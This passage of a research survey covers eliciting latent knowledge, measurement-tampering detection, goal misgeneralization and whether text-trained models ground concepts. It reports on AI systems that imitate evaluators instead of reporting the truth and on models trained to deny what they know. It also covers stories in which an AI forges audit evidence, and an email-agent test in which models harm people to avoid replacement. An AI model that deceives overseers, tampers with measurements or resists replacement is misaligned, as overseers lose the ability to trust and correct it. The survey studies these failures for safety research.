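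One objection is that an AI capable enough to be dangerous will know what people mean by "diamond" and "happy". This is probably right about many everyday concepts, and it makes the ghost kind of difficulty seem less central. It doesn't solve the problem of the vault, because a human simulator also understands the question. Training still has to get the system to answer from what it knows about the diamond rather than from its prediction of what a person would say. If training could do that reliably, it would also help with belief-based rewards, which require a way to tell from the agent's beliefs whether the real diamond is in place.

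Another reply to the ghost example is that people already cope with discovering that something they cared about doesn't exist. An AI could try to learn how they would want such cases handled, so it may not need a general rule for translating every concept.

### The weather reporter

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, formalized the worry about the human simulator as a theorem. Their running example is an AI that reads weather reports and answers questions about the weather. The reports give temperature, rainfall and wind speed, but not sunshine, which the AI and its developers can only infer.

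In ELK, "latent" means hidden from the person asking, who may even have the same data as the AI. In an example from Friedl and colleagues, a drone streams its laser measurements to a human operator who cannot interpret them, but the drone's AI can use them to work out the shapes of nearby objects.

An answer counts as truthful if it matches the world, and as honest if it is the value the agent considers most probable given what it has observed. A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken offside call is honest but not truthful. Under certain conditions, a capable enough agent whose observations settle the question will be honest exactly when it is truthful. Rewarding correct answers to questions that people can check therefore sounds promising.

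A broken wind gauge illustrates what capability means here. The AI learns that the gauge has jammed and now always shows "no wind". Its developers check its answers against a different weather station. A robustly capable agent, which acts optimally however conditions change, stops repeating the gauge's reading and estimates the wind from the other measurements or from how windy it usually is.

The agent does this because the other station shows the real wind. The theorem concerns evaluators who can be wrong, which Friedl and colleagues illustrate with an engineer who labels computer code as correct or incorrect. The gauge example also fits if the developers judge the answers by the gauge alone. As long as the gauge works, an AI that aims to report the wind gives the same answers as one that aims to match the developers' conclusions. If the gauge jams at zero during a gale and only the AI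 detects the fault, the first AI will report a gale and the second will report "no wind".

Write $D$ for the AI's answer, $Y$ for the truth and $E$ for the evaluator's conclusion. In a slightly simplified form, the two goals are

$$U = 1 \ \text{ if } D = Y, \qquad\qquad \tilde U = 1 \ \text{ if } D = E,$$

with a score of 0 otherwise. The proof then takes four steps:

1. The evaluator makes no mistakes during training, so the same answers are best for both goals.
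2. An agent that pursues $\tilde U$ everywhere therefore performs perfectly in training.
3. The training strategy is indifferent between agents that perform perfectly in training, so it may produce this one.
4. In some situation outside training the evaluator is wrong, and there the agent gives the evaluator's answer instead of the true one.

According to the theorem, developers who rely only on feedback about an agent's behaviour can't be certain of getting an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct. This holds as long as the evaluator would make a mistake somewhere outside training, as any realistic evaluator would.

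The paper's title is stronger than its theorem, which leaves several possibilities open:

- Honesty could still be likely. The theorem shows that training may produce the evaluator's imitator but gives no probability, and the chance could be tiny.
- Developers could look inside the model. A method that uses the model's internal computation might distinguish two agents whose behaviour in training is identical.
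- The training algorithm might favour honest agents, perhaps because translating is simpler than simulating a person. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent if it could produce either agent for all the developers know, so a better understanding of how training works could take a strategy outside the theorem.

The result is a special case of goal misgeneralization, and Christiano and colleagues had already made the central argument informally. The formal version adds a precise list of assumptions, at least one of which a solution would have to avoid. It assumes that the agent and the developers share the same set of variables, so the theorem doesn't cover ontology mismatch, which a real system might also have.

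Friedl and colleagues also prove a harsher result for cases where the agent can predict mistakes the evaluator makes in training. Suppose the gauge sometimes jams during training, the AI can tell from the rest of the report when this happens, and the developers always believe the gauge. Then only "no wind" gets full marks on those days, so every agent that performs optimally imitates the evaluator. Mistakes that the agent can't predict need not have this effect.

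### Four datasets of misleading measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets for testing whether looking inside a model helps. Each example comes with several yes-or-no measurements of some outcome, and sometimes all of them are positive even though the outcome did not happen.

| Dataset | Outcome | Measurements | How they can all mislead |
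|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A diamond object is still in a Python list after a "robber" and a "protector" have run their code | The vault's printed shine, hardness and description | Code adds an equally hard rock and overwrites the functions that report shine and description |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story by GPT-4 will reach its profit target | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a phone call and the transactions | The AI plans to forge the evidence |
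| Text properties | A text meets a condition that triggers three edits | The edited text contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | Other conditions trigger similar edits |
| Function correctness | A program does what its description asks | The program passes its tests | The tests miss the error |

An example of the last kind is a function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first, and still passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4.

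Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements always match the outcome, and an untrusted part, where they sometimes don't. The trusted examples are like the easy cases in the vault that people fully understand. Some untrusted examples have measurements that don't match the outcome, but the detector's training data doesn't show which ones. The diamond dataset had 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted training examples. About 10,000 of the untrusted examples had three positive measurements. Of these, about 8,000 had a diamond (real positives) and about 2,000 didn't (fake positives).

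Roger and colleagues trained a language model to predict the measurements, making it the counterpart of the vault's predictor. They then tried to turn it into a detector without using the true outcomes. A detector's score is the chance that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

Their most successful method uses signs of failed tampering. If the vault's shine and hardness indicate a diamond but its description doesn't, something has probably interfered. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to separate such inconsistent cases from trusted ones, then applied it to cases where every measurement was positive. The method relies on successful and failed tampering producing similar activations.

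On the diamonds, this probe scored 0.93. The paper is inconsistent about how close that is to the score of a probe trained on the true outcomes. According to one passage, four methods nearly match such a probe, but according to another, none comes close. The same method also did best on the stories and the text properties, but scored well below one trained on the true outcomes. On function correctness, it did worse than the simplest baselines. Neither the text properties nor the programs contain strong traces of failed tampering, which may explain some of the difference.

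These results are from 2023, on models with 350 million to 7 billion weights. The examples were fixed in advance, so no AI was trying to get past the detector. An AI trained against such a detector might learn to tamper in ways the detector misses.

Even in 2023, asking a capable chatbot was an easier way to do well on some of the datasets. GPT-4's answers served as the true outcomes for the stories. Roger and colleagues left this method out because they expect it to fail in the cases that matter most. Text written by people contains no examples of questions answered with superhuman understanding, so a model that learned from it may act as a human simulator, answering with what people would think.

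In a blog post on the work, also called *Benchmarks for detecting measurement tampering*, the researchers guess that measurement tampering is the most important and tractable kind of ELK problem. Their example is an AI that runs a power plant and might hack the electricity meters. A critical comment on *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* objects that people can't construct robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks they would want advanced AI to do. The objection has force for a task such as judging whether a research plan is sound, which has no obvious counterpart to a second meter, but it matters less for power plants and vaults.

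### Later attempts

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, try to learn both candidate answers at once. Their method trains two or more classifiers to fit the trusted labels and to disagree confidently on a set share of the unlabelled cases, starting with those where they already disagree most. In the vault, one classifier might track the diamond and another the measurements. The method performed competitively on the 2023 benchmark without using the untrusted measurements.

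Someone then has to choose between the classifiers. Daniels and colleagues suggest using a few correctly labelled hard cases, but people may not have any for the vault. A cautious operator could instead reject every plan on which the classifiers disagree, but would lose some good plans. The designers also have to guess how often the two concepts differ. In tests on other datasets, a version built on the assumption that they would differ in at least half the cases did poorly when they differed less often.

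Another approach is to flag cases where a model's internal activity looks unusual. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained one group of names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained another. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with names from the first group. They then had to spot when a model was following the faulty rule on hard questions with new names.

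The best detector averaged 0.94 on Mistral 7B but only 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama, average scores were poor even for some tasks where the model had clearly learned the faulty rule, such as judging a text's sentiment. No detector worked across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues think such detectors may be good enough for low-stakes uses but not yet for high-stakes ones.

All these detectors need trusted examples, and people may overlook some tampering when they collect them. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) measured the effect of such oversights using an image classifier with a hidden trigger. When 5 percent of the trusted images contained the trigger, the score of the worst-affected version fell from 0.997 to 0.878. The loss was noticeable but moderate, at least for a planted trigger in small images.

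Researchers can sometimes extract a model's hidden knowledge without looking inside the model. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact but deny knowing it. One model wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective techniques supplied the opening words of the model's reply and let it continue, which revealed the secret. The researchers had planted these secrets, so they could check whether the techniques worked. But in the vault, a wrong answer obtained this way might look just like a right one.

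*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality and stating that quality in the input. When the model is used, the input would indicate an ideal evaluator. The proposal cites earlier studies in which a model's internal states predicted whether a statement was true even when the model's text was misleading, so the model may already have the knowledge it needs. But training includes no ideal evaluator, so the model has to extrapolate beyond its feedback. It could end up giving the truth, or only what the most careful person would conclude.

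## The coin at the end of the level: when training cannot tell two goals apart

The AI that aimed to match its developers' conclusions about the wind got full marks in training because those conclusions were correct there. Two goals can also earn the same marks when no evaluator makes a mistake. The best-known example is a video game in which the reward program is always right and the agent can see the coin it is supposed to collect.

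### A coin that never moved

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game CoinRun to test how well trained agents cope with levels they have not seen. A program generates the levels. The agent starts at the far left, must get past monsters and other obstacles, and earns its only reward by touching a coin at the far right. In every level, the goals "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" require the same moves.

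In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels, with the coin always next to the end wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

The share of coins collected is weak evidence of which goal an agent has learned, because the coin often lies on the way to the end of the level. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment and found that its agent got the coin in 59.1 percent of 50,000 test levels. A program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.5 percent. The agent's small lead could come entirely from being better at staying alive. Its behaviour in individual levels is better evidence. In one, it kept jumping against the right-hand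 wall with the coin visible behind it.

Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would touch an invisible coin by accident. Their agents touched the coin a little more often than that, so it may have attracted them slightly.

Agents went for the coin far more reliably when 2 percent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, and a larger share helped further. In those levels, an agent that runs past the coin earns nothing, so the reward favours one goal over the other. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents learned to find coins anywhere even when the training coins were spread over only the rightmost fifth of each level. In a maze game where the agent looks for cheese, though, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large area before agents stopped using its usual location as a guide.

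### What the agents learned instead

"Get to the right-hand end" is itself ambiguous, since the agent could be moving right or heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall passable, and agents went through it all 114 times they reached it.

The training method also uses a second network, the critic, which estimates future reward to guide what the agent learns. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. So one training run had produced two substitutes for the coin, "move right" in the part that acts and "reach the wall" in the critic, and the agent may not have learned a single goal.

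In another maze, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. In training, following the colour or the shape would have led to the same reward, so we can't use the reward to determine which choice is right.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found the opposite tendency, with shape usually counting for more than colour. The two experiments used different objects and images, so I would be wary of drawing a general rule from either.

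The 108 agents trained on one goal object, or on two in succession, and then chose between pairs of objects, some with colours and shapes that were new to them. A single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 percent of held-out pairs. The agents had fairly consistent preferences even where training had left the goal open. They also kept some preference for features rewarded in the first stage after a second stage that did not reward them, so the latest reward alone does not reliably predict what an agent will pursue.

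A substitute goal does not have to match the intended one perfectly. In the keys-and-chests task, the agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. Langosco and colleagues trained it in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key made sense. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were easier to learn from because they appear more often than rewards.

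### Copying someone who saw more

An agent could run past the coin for different reasons. Suppose the agent could not see the coin and had learned by copying a player who could. Moving the coin around in training would not help, because the agent still could not tell where it was.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that such a copy can also become wrongly confident. In the paper's example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trains on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records leave out what the expert knew. The model correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

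This makes it a perfect forecaster of the expert. If the expert opens box 1, the prize must be there. But when the model has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random, say box 1, and then treats its own choice as if the expert had made it. It becomes certain that the prize is in box 1. With $\Theta$ for the prize's location and $A$ for the box opened, the model uses the first of these probabilities when it should use the second:

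$$P(\Theta = 1 \mid A = 1) = 1, \qquad P(\Theta = 1 \mid \mathrm{do}(A = 1)) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The "do" marks an action chosen without knowledge of $\Theta$. The model can infer where the prize was from the result of such an action, but not from the action itself. Ortega and colleagues call the mistake of treating the action as evidence an auto-suggestive delusion.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives a language-model version of this problem. A model is asked who wrote a research paper, doesn't know, and guesses "Maxwell". The name is now part of its context, and in the text it learned from, people who named an author mostly knew who it was. The model therefore treats its own guess as an observation and continues as if Maxwell had written the paper.

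Douglas and colleagues tested a remedy on a padlock with 15 switches. The correct setting of ten switches was the same in every game, and that of the other five changed at random. They first trained a small model on games by players who knew the whole code, so it learned to expect success once those players had set the last switches. They then retrained it on its own attempts, labelled with the actual results. This removed most of its false confidence. The gap between its predicted and actual chances of success, on a scale where zero is perfect, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its accuracy at opening the lock rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 percent, because retraining could not supply the five random settings.

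Many developers now train language models on their own outputs, which may reduce such delusions, though the padlock experiment is far too small to show by how much. Some methods instead train a model to imitate a copy of itself that has seen the answer. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied this with a 7-billion-weight reasoning model. On hard maths problems, its responses contained an average of about 183 expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "maybe", when it worked unaided, and about nine when it was given the full solution.

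Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses that it had written either unaided or with the solution in view. Training on the unaided responses lowered its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, only from 54.8 to 51.0 percent, while training on the others lowered it to 20.2 percent. The model had learned to work as if it had an answer that it would not have at test time. The responses written with the solution in view were also much shorter, so this comparison alone can't show how much of the drop came from the missing doubts and how much from the missing reasoning. In chemistry, related training improved performance, and Kim and colleagues think the harm is greatest when the test problems vary widely.

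### Not knowing which world this is

An agent can also fail when it has the right goal and everything it needs is in the input. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can peek through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95 percent of the time, or read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. It can learn to read every map in its training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. In a new zoo whose map is drawn in an unfamiliar style, it may read the map correctly only 80 percent of the time, and peeking would be better.

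Their argument that this amounts to partial observability runs as follows:

1. Training covers a limited number of situations.
2. Many different sets of rules fit everything the agent met there. They agree about the training maps and disagree about what some new maps mean.
3. In a new zoo, one set of rules is the true one, and nothing tells the agent which.
4. The true rules are therefore a latent variable. The agent faces a POMDP, even though the map in front of it contains the whole answer.
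5. If the agent's starting probabilities for the rules are right, its expected score in new situations equals its expected score in this POMDP.
6. Ordinary training looks for the policy that scores best in the training situations, where the agent has no such uncertainty left and gains nothing by hedging.

The best policy under uncertainty can look wrong in every world the agent considers possible. Peeking makes sense only because the agent does not know the true rules. If it knew them, it would read the map and never peek, whatever the rules were.

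Ghosh and colleagues tested this with pictures of clothing. An agent had to name the item in a picture. It could keep guessing until it was right, but it lost a point for each wrong guess. A standard agent that got a new picture wrong repeated the same wrong answer indefinitely. It had learned every label in training, so it never had a reason to change its answer.

Suppose the agent gives three labels probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If it tries them in that order, it makes 0.5 wrong guesses on average. If it can't remember its earlier guesses, its best plan is to guess at random in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities, which leads to about 1.7 wrong guesses on average. If it always guesses the most likely label and an episode allows 50 guesses, it makes an average of $0.4 \times 50 = 20$ wrong guesses.

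Ghosh and colleagues' method trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises them for diverging from a combined policy, which keeps any action that at least one of them favours. It beat a standard method in three of four video games and matched it in the fourth. After training on only 50 mazes, an agent using the standard method did worse in new mazes than an untrained agent, but one using their method did not. They acknowledge that four policies only crudely approximate all the worlds an agent might be in.

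CoinRun also fits this description. In one possible world the coin gives the reward, and in another reaching the right-hand end does. An agent that allowed for both possibilities would pick up the coin and then run to the wall. Armstrong and colleagues built an agent like this, using images from 50 of the new levels without any rewards. Their algorithm found two reward functions that fitted the training levels but differed on the new ones. An agent that pursued the average of the two got the coin in 65.4 percent of levels. When a person picked the correct reward function, further training raised this to 71.7 percent.

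### Searching for the levels that matter

Moving the coin in 2 percent of levels worked because the researchers already knew which two goals to separate. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, looked for a way to find such levels without knowing the substitute goal in advance. Their method relies on regret, the difference between the best score possible in a level $\theta$ and the score that the agent's policy $\pi$ gets there:

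$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

Suppose reaching the cheese in a maze is worth 1 point, and the cheese is in the corner in all but one of every 1,000 mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 points on average. If training stops anywhere within 0.01 points of the best average, it may well stop at this agent. But in a maze with the cheese elsewhere, the agent's regret can be a full point, however rare such mazes are. Minimax-regret training therefore looks for the policy whose worst regret in any level is smallest:

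$$\min_\pi \max_\theta G(\pi;\theta).$$

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that ordinary training can produce an agent with the substitute goal whenever the levels that separate the goals are rarer than training's margin of error. They also prove that a policy within the same margin of the minimax-regret optimum scores, on average, within that margin of the best possible on any mix of the available levels. The second proof assumes that the agent can see which level it is in, so that some policy has no regret on any level. If the agent's input hid the cheese, every policy would have some regret, and the guarantee would weaken accordingly.

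In practice, a second program collects levels where the agent's regret seems high, and the agent trains on those. The simpler version only replays levels that the random generator has produced, while a more advanced one also makes small changes to them. Both can estimate regret by comparing the agent's recent average score in a level with its best score there or, in an idealised test, with the true maximum, which a separate algorithm computes.

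The researchers tried three maze tasks and varied the share of levels that distinguished the two goals, from one in 100,000 to one in ten. Ordinary training learned the right goal only when that share reached about one in ten in two of the tasks and about one in 100 in the third. In the task where the cheese was usually in the corner, every regret-based method succeeded at one in 100. The regret-based method that edits levels and knows the true maximum remained robust in all three tasks, even at one in 100,000.

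With estimated regret, the same version did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests. Suppose a maze has ten keys and three chests, and the agent has never opened more than one chest because it spends its time collecting keys. Its best score so far is 1, so its estimated regret is about zero, although its true regret is 2. The program then skips the mazes that would teach the agent to stop hoarding keys.

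The search also worked poorly when useful levels were extremely rare, and it could not help when there were none, unless its edits could create them. Because it relies on the reward being correct in the levels it finds, it would not have caught the robot hand's false grasp, which earned as much reward as a real one.

### Would richer input help?

The coin was on the screen all along, so a sharper picture of the level would not have helped the CoinRun agent. Even observing the reward directly may not be enough. Google DeepMind (2022) describes an agent that should visit coloured spheres in the correct order but has learned to follow another agent. When the other agent takes a wrong route, the first keeps following and loses points, even though it can observe the negative reward.

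More input can also give a system more misleading cues to learn from. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) recounts a standard example of a system that learns to drive by copying a person. If its camera shows the dashboard as well as the road, it may learn to brake when the brake light is already on. In the recordings, the light comes on when the driver brakes, but the driver was reacting to a hazard on the road. Hiding the dashboard would remove that shortcut. For the model with the two boxes, by contrast, adding a label that shows where the prize is would solve the problem.

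Language models can learn similar shortcuts. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes an experiment in which harmful and harmless prompts were written in different styles. The models learned to use the style as their cue to behave safely, and acted unsafely when the style changed. The researchers planted the shortcut deliberately, so the experiment shows that such learning is possible, but not how common it is.

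The documents a model is trained on first can determine which of two goals it learns from the same later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on identical conversations that expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could reflect a liking for affordable things or for American ones. Before the conversations, one copy had been trained on documents that attributed the preferences to affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to pro-American values. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

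They also tested the method on a more serious problem, in which a model working as an email agent learns that it may be replaced and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm. Training on documents that explain the intended values, and then on example conversations, cut the rate of harmful behaviour from 68 to 5 percent in one model and from 54 to 7 percent in another. Neither stage alone came close to these results in that comparison, although for one of the models a much larger set of examples with written reasoning eventually matched the two stages combined.

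In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini on documents about AIs behaving badly, which made it less aligned in situations close to those in the documents. The effect tended to disappear after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and the effects of training on documents of this general kind did not carry over to more realistic tests. This does not directly contradict the study by Li and colleagues, who used documents that explained the examples to come and then fine-tuned on those examples. But it suggests that a model may lose an interpretation it learned from documents if it is then trained for a long time on something else that is rewarded.

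## Concepts learned from text alone

The documents about cheese could teach a model to prefer affordable things only because the model already had a usable concept of "affordable". Language models get most of their concepts from text. Text is probably good enough for learning about prices, which people also handle mostly as words and numbers. But designers may also want an AI system to have goals about pain, warmth and a safe grip, which text describes but does not contain.

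### Rating a flower

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models' concepts with people's by comparing how each rated words. The people's ratings came from two existing collections. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on features such as how good, exciting or large the thing a word names is. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience the thing through each of six senses and through movements of five parts of the body. "Flower", for example, has separate ratings for smell and for movements of the torso. About 4,442 words appear in both collections.

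The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI and PaLM and Gemini from Google. They received the same instructions as the people, with one exception. When the researchers asked how much "you" experience a word through the senses, the reply was that a model has no body, so the researchers asked how much human beings experience it. The test therefore measures how well a model can report human experience.

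The simplest way to measure similarity is to check, one feature at a time, whether a model ranks the words in the same order as the average person. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. GPT-4 reached 0.93 for how good or bad a thing is, 0.76 for touch, and 0.66 for movements of the hands and arms.

Xu, Peng and colleagues also compared each model with individual people. A model falls short on a feature only if it agrees with individuals less well than they agree with each other.

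The last measure combines all the features of one kind. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, but pasta is more like noodles when taste and appearance are included. The researchers treated each word's ratings as coordinates, calculated the distance between every pair of words, and correlated the model's distances with each person's. The table shows how much lower this correlation was than the one for non-sensory features.

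| Kind of feature | Comparisons with no clear shortfall | Drop in correlation, OpenAI models | Drop in correlation, Google models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensory | 16 of 28 | – | – |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 | about 0.02 | about 0.23 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 | about 0.21 | about 0.22 |

Overall, the models' correlation with people was highest on non-sensory features, lower on sensory ones and lowest on movement. OpenAI's models did almost as well on sensory features as on non-sensory ones but did worse on movement, while Google's did worse on sensory features and dropped no further on movement.

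The six sensory and movement comparisons that showed no shortfall were all for GPT-4. They include touch and the hands and arms, which are probably the features most relevant to a safe grip. On both, GPT-4 agreed with individual people better than the people agreed with each other. This is less impressive than it sounds, because one person's ratings are noisy, and a model that answers roughly as the average person would can agree with each individual better than two individuals agree with each other.

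GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for features that correlate with vision in people's ratings. This correlation accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in the improvements from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and 26 percent from PaLM to Gemini. Training on images probably helped, but the newer models also differed from the older ones in other ways, and the companies have published too little about the training to separate the causes.

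The OpenAI ratings date from May and June 2023, so these models are several generations old. Xu, Peng and colleagues later tested DeepSeek-V3, which performed about as well as GPT-4.

More text can also improve a model's sensory ratings. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of about 2,400 words. On a separate set of words, the correlation between the model's distances and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72. The training gave the model many ratings but no new sense. Before this training, its vision ratings had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, although GPT-4o-mini accepts images.

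It is less clear what the model learned. Wu and colleagues trained another copy on sensory information in the form of questions and answers, and its ratings improved much less. On five of the 11 features, they did not improve at all. If training on ratings had given the first copy a better concept of smell or touch, the questions and answers would probably have helped the second copy more. The first copy may mainly have learned how people use the rating scale.

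### What comes to mind for "sympathy"

A rating question specifies which feature the model should consider. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) left that choice to the model. They repeated two experiments that psychologists had run with people, giving 21 models abstract words such as "justice" and asking them to list whatever came to mind. The first experiment's instructions gave "hug, friends, joy, sun" as an example response to "sympathy".

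In that experiment, each model listed four items for each of 293 words, ten times. Another language model sorted the items into four categories: senses and movement, inner states and emotions, social content, and verbal associations. For each category, the researchers correlated how many such items people listed for each word with how many the model listed, then averaged the four correlations.

The best model reached 0.38 in the first experiment and 0.37 in the second, compared with about 0.97 and 0.92 for people. Inner states made up about 33 percent of people's items and about 14 percent of GPT-5.4's, while verbal associations made up about 26 percent of people's items and about 45 percent of GPT-5.4's. Larger models did not do reliably better, and the models resembled one another far more than they resembled people.

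The figures for people compare the averages of two groups, and a single person would presumably score lower. But the models' figures are averages too, and pooling the answers of all 21 models raised the correlation only to 0.39. The first experiment gave the models English translations of German words, which could explain part of the gap but is unlikely to explain most of it, since the second experiment used different words and categories and found nearly the same result.

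The same 21 models did much better when Chlapanis and colleagues asked them for ratings. The best reached 0.76, against about 0.87 for people, and larger models did score higher on this task. On the 93 words in both tasks, the models reached 78 percent of the human level when rating and 32 percent when listing. They evidently have much of the information but leave it out when they aren't asked for it.

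The researchers also looked for this information inside two small models, Gemma 3 4B and 12B. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that often respond to a recognisable theme. For most kinds of content, the best-matching feature had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with people's ratings. This included the senses, even though the models' own stated ratings for them were still far below the human level. When the researchers strengthened a feature linked to social content, the share of social items in the 4B model's lists rose by about 15 percentage points. Some of these features also responded to unrelated words, so they don't match human categories exactly.

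Training models to follow instructions may cause part of the gap. With the same prompt, Qwen3-8B scored 0.45 before that training and 0.36 after it. The limit of 0.38 therefore applies to the 21 instruction-trained models and not to language models in general. Training on images did not seem to help, since the image-trained versions of two Qwen models did slightly worse than the text-only ones.

The wording of a prompt can affect what a model draws on. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) reports that asking a text-only model to "see" or "hear" what a text describes shifts its internal representations towards those of models trained on images or sound. In the listing task, though, asking models to recall moments when they had personally experienced the word made their answers less like people's.

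### The case that text is enough

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, reached a more favourable conclusion by studying models that had learned only to predict text. Their main model, LLaMA3-70B, received a description such as "Earth's natural satellite" and had to supply the word. It was right 80 percent of the time after seeing one example and 89 percent after 24. The researchers then tested whether the relations between the model's internal representations of the descriptions matched people's judgements.

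The representations placed about 91 percent of objects in the category people had chosen, such as animals or food. They also predicted people's ratings on 52 scales, such as the speed of different animals, with a median correlation of 0.82, and helped predict brain activity in people looking at pictures of the objects.

The match was weaker when people had to pick the odd one out of three pictured objects. The representations predicted their choice 52 percent of the time. Guessing would be right 33 percent of the time, and the researchers estimated the best possible score at about 68 percent, because people don't always agree. The predictions were least accurate when people had chosen by colour or texture. Xu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that such information may be inefficient to learn from language, or missing from it.

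Xu, Peng and colleagues found something similar. In both studies, models learned much of the structure of human concepts from text, but less of the perceptual detail. Xu, Zhang and colleagues also point out that a model doesn't necessarily use these representations when it writes ordinary text, which would fit the difference between listing and rating.

The remaining dispute is largely about what makes something a concept. In conceptual role semantics, a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts and its role in thinking, so text could in principle supply it. In theories of grounded cognition, sensory and bodily experience is part of the meaning. Both sides can cite evidence from people born blind. Their colour concepts resemble those of sighted people in some tests, but what they know about colour differs markedly.

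### Cameras and force sensors

Current models also accept images, and some experiments give them readings from a robot's sensors. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), language models controlled a simulated arm in a kitchen. After each movement, they received pictures of the scene and force readings from the gripper. Newer models were better at reaching and grasping objects, but the best completed only 5.5 percent of the tasks.

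The models did far better when they supervised a separate neural network already trained to turn camera images and an instruction into arm movements. Berman and colleagues conclude that a model's score depends as much on the robot and the method of control as on the model. A dropped plate is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the concept of a firm grip, since the model may have the concept and still be unable to position the fingers.

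Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) reported much higher success on a different test. Each model controlled a simulated humanoid with a head camera. It had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested on ten new scenes per task. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, including every attempt at the toy piano, abacus and conveyor-belt assembly tasks. Handling dishes and cloth was much harder. All the models together got five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

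These models can combine what they learned from text with what they see and with the results of their own practice, so a study of text-only concepts no longer covers everything they can use. It may still describe the many agents that receive only text while they work.

### From a concept to a goal

Even if a model's concept of pain differs from a person's, the model will not necessarily treat pain differently. Someone born blind, for example, can set out to buy a red coat and check the colour by asking a shop assistant. Similar concepts do not guarantee similar treatment either, since a nurse and a torturer may have much the same concept of pain.

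A concept used in a goal has to pick out the right things well enough to guide action. A robot that should hold a patient's arm safely needs to distinguish a safe grip from a harmful one and predict which movements lead to each. It doesn't need to rate the word "grip" as people would. But if its concept doesn't distinguish the two grips, it can't aim for one and avoid the other, and the pointers problem becomes acute. Even a good concept can't replace a missing observation. The model that ran a shop in Anthropic's Project Vend surely had the concept of a delivery, but it could learn about its own shop only through messages.

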